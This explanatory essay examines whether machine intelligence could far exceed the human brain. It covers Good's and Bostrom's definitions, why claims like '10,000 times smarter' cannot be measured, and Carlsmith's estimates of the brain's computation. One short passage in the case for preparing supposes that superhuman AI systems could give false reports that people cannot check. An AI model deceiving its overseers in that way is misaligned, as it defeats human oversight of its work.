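# Could machine intelligence far exceed the human brain, and what would that mean for planning and oversight?

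## What does it mean to say that a machine exceeds the human brain?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence, in most accounts a computer system, that would far surpass human ability in almost every kind of mental work. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, remarked in 1951 that if a machine could think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the modern debate to that warning and to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. For decades afterwards, the subject was discussed mostly by philosophers and science-fiction writers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the coming decade. AGI is a system about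 as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. The paper is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which might follow AGI.

The claim that a machine "exceeds the human brain" can be about its capacity, its capability or its power. People who argue about superintelligence often slide from one of these meanings to another.

### Capacity, capability and power

Capacity means the physical resources of a brain or a machine: how many operations it performs per second, how much it can store, and how fast it can move information. Capability means what a system can achieve on tasks, whatever resources it uses. Power means the ability to change events in the world, and it depends on access and resources as well as capability.

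A pocket calculator instantly gives the product of 317 and 913, which most people cannot work out in their heads. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, uses this multiplication to point out that an AI of strictly human level would fail at it too. The calculator therefore exceeds a person in capability at arithmetic, but it has far less capacity than a brain, and it has no power because it cannot act on its answer.

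A chess engine, a program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions, is a more impressive machine with the same uneven abilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives the speed of the fastest supercomputer that December as 1.5 trillion operations per second, which is 1.5 per cent of the lower of the paper's two estimates for the human brain. So, by that estimate, a machine had overtaken the best human player before any machine had the capacity of a brain. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, and a member of the IBM team had to move its pieces.

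*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) calls systems of this sort "savants", and *AI as IA* (2025) notes that Bostrom's term is "domain-specific" superintelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, compared human abilities to a landscape and the advance of computers to a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, which flooded first. Chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are the high peaks. "Smarter than a human" is therefore an ambiguous description of a machine that exceeds people in some abilities but not in others.

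Power should be considered separately from capability, because capability alone does not provide it. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts. An intelligence with no outputs is like a patient with locked-in syndrome, and cannot harm or help anyone however clever it is. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he directed the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. With the same brain, he could not have done this in Switzerland. Sotos counts words among the peripheral systems, which seems right, so a machine that only talks to people still has some power, depending on how far its listeners act on what it says.

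Human power also depends on more than cognitive ability. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), cites Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and a vast open-pit mine in Utah as examples of what human cognitive abilities can achieve only in combination with the culture and technology people inherit. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, identifies the main disagreement as whether greater capability brings greater power. Writers who worry about superintelligence tend to think this is close to inevitable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not take it for granted, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

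### Neurons, parameters and the units of comparison

A brain's capacity lies in its neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and much of learning appears to consist of these changes. Bostrom used round figures of a hundred billion neurons with five thousand synapses each.

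The usual unit of machine computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on numbers, such as a multiplication. A total amount of computation is given in FLOP, and speed is given in FLOP/s, the number of these steps per second. Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly, because neurons do not do arithmetic in this sense, so any figure for the brain depends on a decision about which of its activities to count.

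Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on. Weights make up most of a model's parameters. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress, defines parameters as the learned numerical values that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A parameter is the nearest thing in a model to the strength of a synapse, but the likeness is rough, and a model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses would not necessarily match the brain's ability.

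Training sets a model's parameters. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, receives text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. The training program compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report. A chip performing 10^15 of these operations per second would need about 3,000 years for such a run, and 100,000 of them at full speed would need under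 twelve days.

A person learns and acts with the same brain tissue, and each new person has to start learning from the beginning. A developer, by contrast, can train a model once and then run as many copies as the available chips allow. A comparison of brain and machine therefore has to specify whether it concerns the resources used for learning or for thinking, and whether it concerns one running copy or all of them.

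### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to Bostrom's superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine would be better at it than people and could build a machine better than itself. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes explicit a step that Good left implicit, called recursive improvement, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building. "Unquestionably" was too strong, because the definition guarantees only that the machine designs better than people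 do, and each round of improvement might still be too small or too slow to drive the next.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes this condition in full, but people who repeat the line often leave it out. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a web page of extracts from the paper, stops just before it. The extracts also show that Good was hopeful about such a machine. He believed that human survival depended on building it early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the twentieth century ended, though none did.

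Bostrom replaced Good's word with "superintelligence" and kept most of the meaning. In 1998 he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creative work in science. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all" fields of interest. Both definitions concern capability. They leave open what a superintelligence is made of, how much capacity it has and whether it is conscious, and neither mentions power. The words "virtually all" exclude calculators and chess engines, but the 2014 definition puts no number on "greatly".

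Bostrom's book made the subject respectable to some readers and irritated others. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than any earlier work on the topic, but Wilks, who spent a career in AI research, thought it closer to science fiction than to technical or philosophical analysis. One lasting complaint, made in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, is that Bostrom never settles what intelligence is and shifts between three conceptions of it.

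Later writers have also changed which humans the machine is compared with. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard for AGI, but they require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. In their example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine could pass Bostrom's 1998 test and fail this one. Many authors also use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) points out, so two people can expect exactly the same machines and still disagree about whether those machines will "exceed humans".

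### Faster, larger or better in kind

Bostrom's book describes three ways an intellect could be superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem to it to move very slowly. Wilks objects that fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody thinks they are intelligent, and that a person with a superfast mind would still turn the pages of a telephone directory at normal speed. Both points are true, but the first doesn't apply to Bostrom's definition, which starts with a whole human mind and speeds it up. The second is a stronger objection because it shows that faster thinking helps least when a task depends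 on the speed of physical events. Bostrom partly answers it by suggesting that a fast mind might live in a virtual world or have a very small body.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). It does best on work that divides into parts. Ten people searching the web for one fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person thinking and acting ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. Companies and governments are modest collective intelligences, and they tend to react slowly because their members must talk to one another. Good (1962) noted that machines might avoid this delay. Human committees depend on "the slow medium of speech", but machines with close enough links could act as one, and whether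 they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that by 2014 he was treating firms, academic communities and humankind as a whole as ways of increasing intelligence.

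A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. Bostrom explains this by comparing people with other animals, noting that no number of mice would ever produce a proof in geometry, however long they had. A mind as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals would do things that people cannot do at all. Yampolskiy cites the AI researcher François Chollet on tasks where human thought already fails, such as reasoning about spaces of four or more dimensions. But superior quality gives no advantage in games that everyone can play perfectly. Yudkowsky points out in *Superintelligent* that a superintelligence could not beat a competent person at noughts and crosses.

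Bostrom held that any one of these forms could in time develop the technology for the others. Wilks finds this odd because faster processors have not by themselves made AI better; improvements came from new theories and algorithms and from greater capacity. But Bostrom's claim is about fast minds that do research, which faster processors alone do not do. If a system could do a researcher's job a thousand times as fast, one would expect it to produce better theories and algorithms, at least where experiments did not slow it down.

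### The argument for preparing

The case for careful preparation has five steps: machines can exceed the human brain, the margin could be large, this could happen soon enough to matter, people may then be unable to check what the systems do, and people should therefore prepare before such systems exist.

The most widely supported claim is that machines can exceed human brains at all. Carlsmith accepts it because the brain's limits on cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory need not apply to a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that high-level thought uses quantum states inside the brain's cells, which would be a reason to doubt that ordinary computers could imitate it. Bostrom considers their proposal implausible.

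Carlsmith's limits also suggest that the margin could be large, because a designer could relax several of them at once. But the philosopher Vincent Müller objects in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single scale on which every mind can be ranked.

The belief that machines could soon exceed the human brain rests largely on recursive improvement, which might compress decades of progress into a much shorter period. Ord disputes the most extreme version of this idea. He argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models imply. He does not rule out growth faster than exponential, and he thinks such growth could outpace safety research and society's ability to respond.

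If AI capability exceeded human understanding, people might have no reliable way to tell good work from bad, or honest reports from false ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), however, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. According to a summary of the same title, their proposed controls include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system may access.

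The argument for preparing also depends on the assumption that high intelligence alone would not make a system benevolent. Müller notes that philosophers in the Kantian tradition have disagreed, expecting greater rationality to bring better moral understanding. Sotos accepts that a superintelligence might be hostile but argues for first securing the dangerous tools that already exist, such as engineered microbes and nuclear weapons, because malicious people with savant software could use them sooner.

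## Can a machine be "many times" as intelligent as a person?

Predictions that machines will far exceed human intelligence often include a number. In 2018 the futurist Ian Pearson told an audience in Dubai that AI "could be billions of times smarter than humans". Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has predicted for several years that a machine will be 10,000 times as intelligent as people. Pearson's number is not based on any measurement, and Son's comes from a comparison between people and goldfish.

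### Where the numbers came from

Pearson spoke on a panel hosted by the broadcaster CNBC. IQ is the only unit in his remarks as Kharpal reported them in *AI will be 'billions of times' smarter than humans*. Pearson wanted to link computers to human brains so that people would have "the same IQ" as the machine, but he named no test, speed or quantity that would be billions of times larger. In 2022, the newspaper *La Presse* ran a headline about AI becoming a billion times smarter than the human brain by mid-century. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied in *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science* that the best researchers "cannot seriously make such predictions" and do not even agree on how fast AI will advance.

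Son's predicted multiple has changed several times, and so has its baseline. In February 2017 he predicted that within 30 years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average person, according to Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*. By October 2023 he was predicting that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030, as reported in Fortune's *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023). In June 2024 his multiple was 10,000, which Fortune (2024) reported as a comparison with the most intelligent person on the planet. In his own message to shareholders that month, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) wrote only "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans".

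Son explained the figure of 10,000 in his October 2023 speech. According to Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a Japanese account of the speech, he said that a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person, so an AI 10,000 times ahead of people would be to them what they are to goldfish. He was still using the comparison in December 2025, when he told South Korea's president that "we will become fish", according to AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025).

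So Son was multiplying neurons, a measure of capacity. His number leaves out learning, though he said in the same speech that the strength of an intelligence depends on both neurons and learning. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, so neuron counts are also a poor guide to capability. In 2023 Son applied the figure of 10,000 to the combined intelligence of humanity, but by 2024 he was applying it to individuals. If intelligence could be added up in this way, the two claims might differ by a factor of billions.

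Son's message to shareholders also applies the ten-thousandfold figure to outcomes, suggesting that superintelligence could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. That prediction can be tested, because accidents can be counted, but it doesn't follow from a comparison of human and goldfish neuron counts.

### Why IQ cannot be multiplied

Whether "ten times as intelligent" means anything depends on the kind of scale used to measure intelligence. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual distinctions between kinds of scale in 1946. An ordinal scale only ranks things. For example, the Mohs scale of mineral hardness puts talc at 1 and diamond at 10, but diamond is not ten times as hard as talc. The numbers show only that diamond scratches talc.

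An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50.

Statements that one thing is "many times" another make sense only on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a zero that means "none". Length and mass are measured on ratio scales. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether we measure in metres or feet.

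IQ is closest to an ordinal scale, which only ranks people. Test-makers give a test to a large sample of people, work out what share of the sample each person outscored, and convert that share into a score on a bell curve. By convention, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 15. Someone who outscores about 98 per cent of people gets 130, or 1.3 times the average. If the test-makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would get 700, or 1.4 times the average. The ratio depends on the scale they chose, so it doesn't show that the person is 1.3 or 1.4 times as intelligent as average.

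The Q in IQ stands for "quotient", because early testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age. A five-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had a quotient of two, but this didn't mean that the child had twice as much intelligence as other five-year-olds.

IQ ranks people within a population, so it also has a practical ceiling. On the usual bell curve, the top-ranked person out of eight billion would score about 195. In 2017, Son predicted a computer with an IQ of 100,000. That is 6,660 standard deviations above the average, and no population could be large enough for anyone to rank that high.

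### The Legg-Hutter score

A measure that made no reference to a human population would avoid these problems. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked on *From AGI to ASI*, proposed one in 2007. They defined the intelligence of an agent, written π, as its performance summed over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

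An environment is anything in which an agent can act and receive rewards, such as a maze, a game or a simulated market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. A ten-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit program gives about a millionth.

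The score has a true zero, so it looks like a ratio scale. But the weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. If a person scored 0.1, nothing could be more than ten times as intelligent, not even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. A machine could be 10,000 times as intelligent as a person only if the person scored 0.0001 or less.

Nobody can find out a person's actual score, because the formula cannot be computed. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Researchers can approximate the score by testing an agent on a sample of environments, but the result depends on the sample.

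A program's length, and therefore the score, also depends on the language the program is written in or, formally, on the reference machine that runs it. This weakness matters more for multiples than the previous one. Suppose there are only two games, and a machine earns 0.9 of the possible reward in the first and 0.3 in the second, while a person earns 0.3 and 0.6. In one language, the first game takes one bit to describe and the second takes three, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. The machine then scores 0.49 and the person 0.23, which makes the machine 2.2 times as intelligent. If another language reverses the lengths, the machine scores 0.26 and the person 0.34.

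With infinitely many environments, the disagreement still has some limit. A program's length in any two languages differs by at most the length of a translator between them. But each bit changes the weight by a factor of two, so a translator of only 100 bits allows the weights to differ by a factor of up to about 10^30. Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with a significant gap between AGI and ASI. They don't use it literally, and their argument doesn't require exact ratios.

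### Quantities that can be multiplied

Some narrower measures do have a true zero, and with these "ten times" has a definite meaning.

Speed is the simplest measure. One can time a person and a machine on the same task, done to the same standard, and divide. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives a speed multiple of 10,000. Transistors switch billions of times a second, whereas even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand switching steps to imitate each spike, it could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The thousand is an illustration rather than an estimate, so the 10,000 derived from it is too. Son's figure is also 10,000, but it is not a multiple of speed.

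Copies are also easy to count. A thousand copies can do a thousand times as many separate tasks as one copy, but none is more capable than the original.

Cost per task can change greatly while capability stays the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under 1,000 dollars in ten years, but the system doing it would be no more intelligent. They also cite studies finding that the prices developers charge for reaching a fixed test score have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of five to thirteen each year.

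The evaluation organisation METR has popularised a newer measure, the length of task a system can complete. Evaluators time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to an AI system, and find the length at which the system succeeds half the time. If that length rises from one hour to ten, the tenfold increase is real, but it is an increase in how long the tasks take people. A ten-hour task may be ten one-hour tasks in a row, or it may contain a single step that most people would never manage.

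Finally, a system can be measured by the size of the group of people it can match. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for ASI this way: in about one year, the system must beat tens of thousands of experts who are given ten. A group of that size is roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because what people can do depends on their tools, and with good enough tools they could build an ASI and let it solve the problem for them.

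The standard is demanding but hard to test, since nobody can assemble such a group for every task. It also doesn't convert neatly into a multiple of one person, because a large group can do worse than a single expert. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by counting the best result the group could produce, whether from one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size.

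With any of these measures, one quantity can increase enormously while another increases only slightly. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper that responds to Pearson's "billions", treats intelligence as the ability to predict and plan. It uses a simple equation for an object whose motion is chaotic, so small errors in the starting position soon become large. Measuring that position to within a ten-billionth of a metre gives useful predictions for 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more accurately extends this to 74 seconds, only 1.5 times as long. The error grows by a roughly constant factor each second, so every tenfold gain in accuracy adds about four seconds. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines would be only modestly better than people. That goes too far, because plenty of intellectual work, such as proving theorems or writing software,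 does not involve forecasting a chaotic system.

### One machine, several multiples

Suppose that a system works ten times as fast as a person, that its owner runs 1,000 copies, and that each copy has a rating 400 Elo points above the best human player of some game. The physicist Arpad Elo designed these ratings for chess. If D is the difference between two players' ratings, the stronger player's expected score per game is

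1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a difference of 400 points the result is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The machine would take about 91 points from 100 games and the person 9, a ratio of ten to one. A difference of 800 points would make it a hundred to one.

Elo is an interval scale. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all the predictions the same, so a machine rated 3,200 is not 14 per cent better than a champion rated 2,800 in any meaningful sense. The scale also becomes less informative as the gap grows. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* points out that if one player wins every game, we cannot tell from the results whether that player is twice as good or a million times as good. Small advantages can also look large. The paper estimates that a player who finds a better move only 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one,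 will win 60 to 70 per cent of games, which is a lead of roughly 70 to 150 points by Elo's formula.

The table compares the imaginary system with the best person. It assumes that the system is equally fast at other work, that a copy costs $2 an hour to run, and that the person costs $100 an hour.

| Quantity | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Speed on a single task | 10 |
| Separate tasks finished in an hour | 10,000 |
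| Separate tasks finished in a week, if the person works 40 hours and the system never stops | 42,000 |
| Points won in games against each other | 10 |
| Tasks finished per dollar | 500 |
| Speed on a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments | just under 2 |

This system would be 10,000 times as productive as the best person alive, but that person would still win about one point in eleven against any copy. Running more copies would not help much in a single game, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes.

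The system would probably fall short of the bar for ASI as well. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work, and an ASI would have to match that in about one year. In that time, the thousand copies would do the equivalent of 42,000 years of work. They might still succeed on problems where skill matters more than hours worked, but the three numbers in the example aren't enough to tell.

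### Kelly's objection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that are different from ours without being "above" us.

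Kelly also argues from engineering that a designer cannot optimize every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. Machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does. Kelly predicts the same for thinking machines.

This is a good objection to Pearson and Son, who put a single number on something that has no single scale. It is weaker against the claim that a machine could be better than people. A system that is ahead of another on every dimension is ahead however one weighs them, and usually only some dimensions matter. A hospital that wants diagnoses might care about accuracy, speed and cost. A system that beat its doctors on all three would be better for that purpose, even if it was worse at other things. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest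 that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad a test could count only tasks of present or future human interest. Comparing systems this way can show which is better, but not how many times better. It also fails when a system is more accurate but costs more, because the answer then depends on how much the hospital cares about each.

The argument about trade-offs is strongest when the specialist and the generalist have the same resources. A modern phone is a general-purpose machine, but it is better at arithmetic than a 1970s pocket calculator because it has far more computing capacity. A system can also contain specialists. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and its operators could train some of them for particular jobs. Kelly may still be right that no single machine will do everything better than people, but this is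 a prediction about engineering, and it doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions.

A machine also doesn't have to surpass people at everything before its abilities matter. Genewein and colleagues expect that real systems may be far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others. Someone defending a computer network needs to know whether an attacker's system is better than the defenders at finding and exploiting software flaws, even if it is worse than people at other tasks.

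## How much can a human brain compute, store and communicate?

Scientists have tried for decades to put numbers on the brain's physical capacity, which can be multiplied in a way that intelligence cannot. The most careful attempt for computation is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might match people. He consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He assumed that the right software already existed, and that the computer had enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy.

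Carlsmith tried four methods. He counted the signals between brain cells, scaled up from parts of the brain that computers can partly imitate, worked out a limit from the brain's energy supply, and looked briefly at how fast the brain moves information.

### Counting signals

The first method, which Carlsmith calls mechanistic, estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain's cells. Imitating every molecule would take an enormous amount. But a process inside a cell can affect a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out or summarise everything else.

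Most of the signals that neuroscientists study are spikes arriving at synapses. A brain has about 10^11 neurons (the best count is 86 billion) and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. The average firing rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but each spike uses energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the brain's energy supply limits the average to a much lower rate. He estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

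Electrodes give higher figures. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, give typical averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second for human recordings. But electrodes may mostly pick up the busiest cells, so Carlsmith gives more weight to the energy figures and uses a range of 0.1 to 1. The number of spikes arriving at synapses each second is then

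low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10^13

high: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 10^15

In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can imitate this with one addition, which is one FLOP. But real synapses sometimes fail to pass a spike on, and their effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for that rise and fall alone. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike to cover such complications.

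Determining whether each neuron fires also takes computation. In one of the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 per second. Hodgkin-Huxley models, which follow the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, can take a million FLOP or more per second. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary, and he uses the Hodgkin-Huxley figure as the top of his range.

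| Part of the model | How many | Budget for each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 to 10^15 per second | 1 to 100 FLOP | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Firing decisions | 10^11 neurons | 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Learning | uncertain | uncertain | probably within the same range |

Learning is a large source of uncertainty, but much of it happens more slowly than spiking and so might need less computing. The brain also signals through chemicals that spread widely through the tissue, direct electrical links between neurons, and glia, cells that neuroscientists long regarded as mere support. Carlsmith argues that these signals are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to tasks, and so would add little to the computing needed. He estimates a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

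The true requirement could lie outside that range. Researchers trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and modelling a whole brain that way might take 10^21 FLOP/s. The requirement could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and many may do overlapping work, so a model might not have to represent each one. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive.

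These estimates depend on neuroscience, which cannot yet explain much simpler systems. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, but still failed to recover a meaningful description of how it processed information. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the worm now reproduce specific behaviours, but these models are still far from simulating the whole animal.

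### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method avoids some of these questions by starting with a job that a computer can do. The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the same job with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying by this ratio gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

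Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different light levels, and signals when something expected fails to appear. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. The evidence is weak because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, and because the same thousandfold uncertainty about scaling from the retina to the brain applies to them.

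Carlsmith made a similar estimate from the visual cortex, which receives the eye's signals. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. If fully matching human recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and the brain does this job with 1 per cent of its visual cortex (0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons), the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

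In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a summary of the longer work, Carlsmith calls his choices for these two assumptions "very made-up". Other plausible choices give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The overlap with the mechanistic range is only mildly reassuring, because assumptions this loose were likely to produce some overlap.

### What energy and communication add

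Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Erasing one bit must release at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Body temperature is 310 kelvin, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

energy per bit: 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

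bits per second: 20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

In 2016, Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, published a figure more than twice as high, 1.6 × 10^22. He used 1.3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, which is probably a mistake, because the formula gives that value with a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm.

An ordinary FLOP erases more than one bit. If each erased eight bits, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s, and with the multiplication circuits in current chips the limit would be about 10^19. These limits don't strictly cap what a computer would need to match a brain, because the brain may not do anything like FLOPs, and a machine can in theory carry out long computations while erasing very few bits. Still, Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the requirement exceeds them, and some experts he consulted were quite confident that it doesn't.

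One reason for their confidence is that neurons are far less energy-efficient than physics allows. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the physical minimum of energy per bit. If that were true of the whole brain, its 20 watts would support roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second, close to the range Carlsmith got by counting signals.

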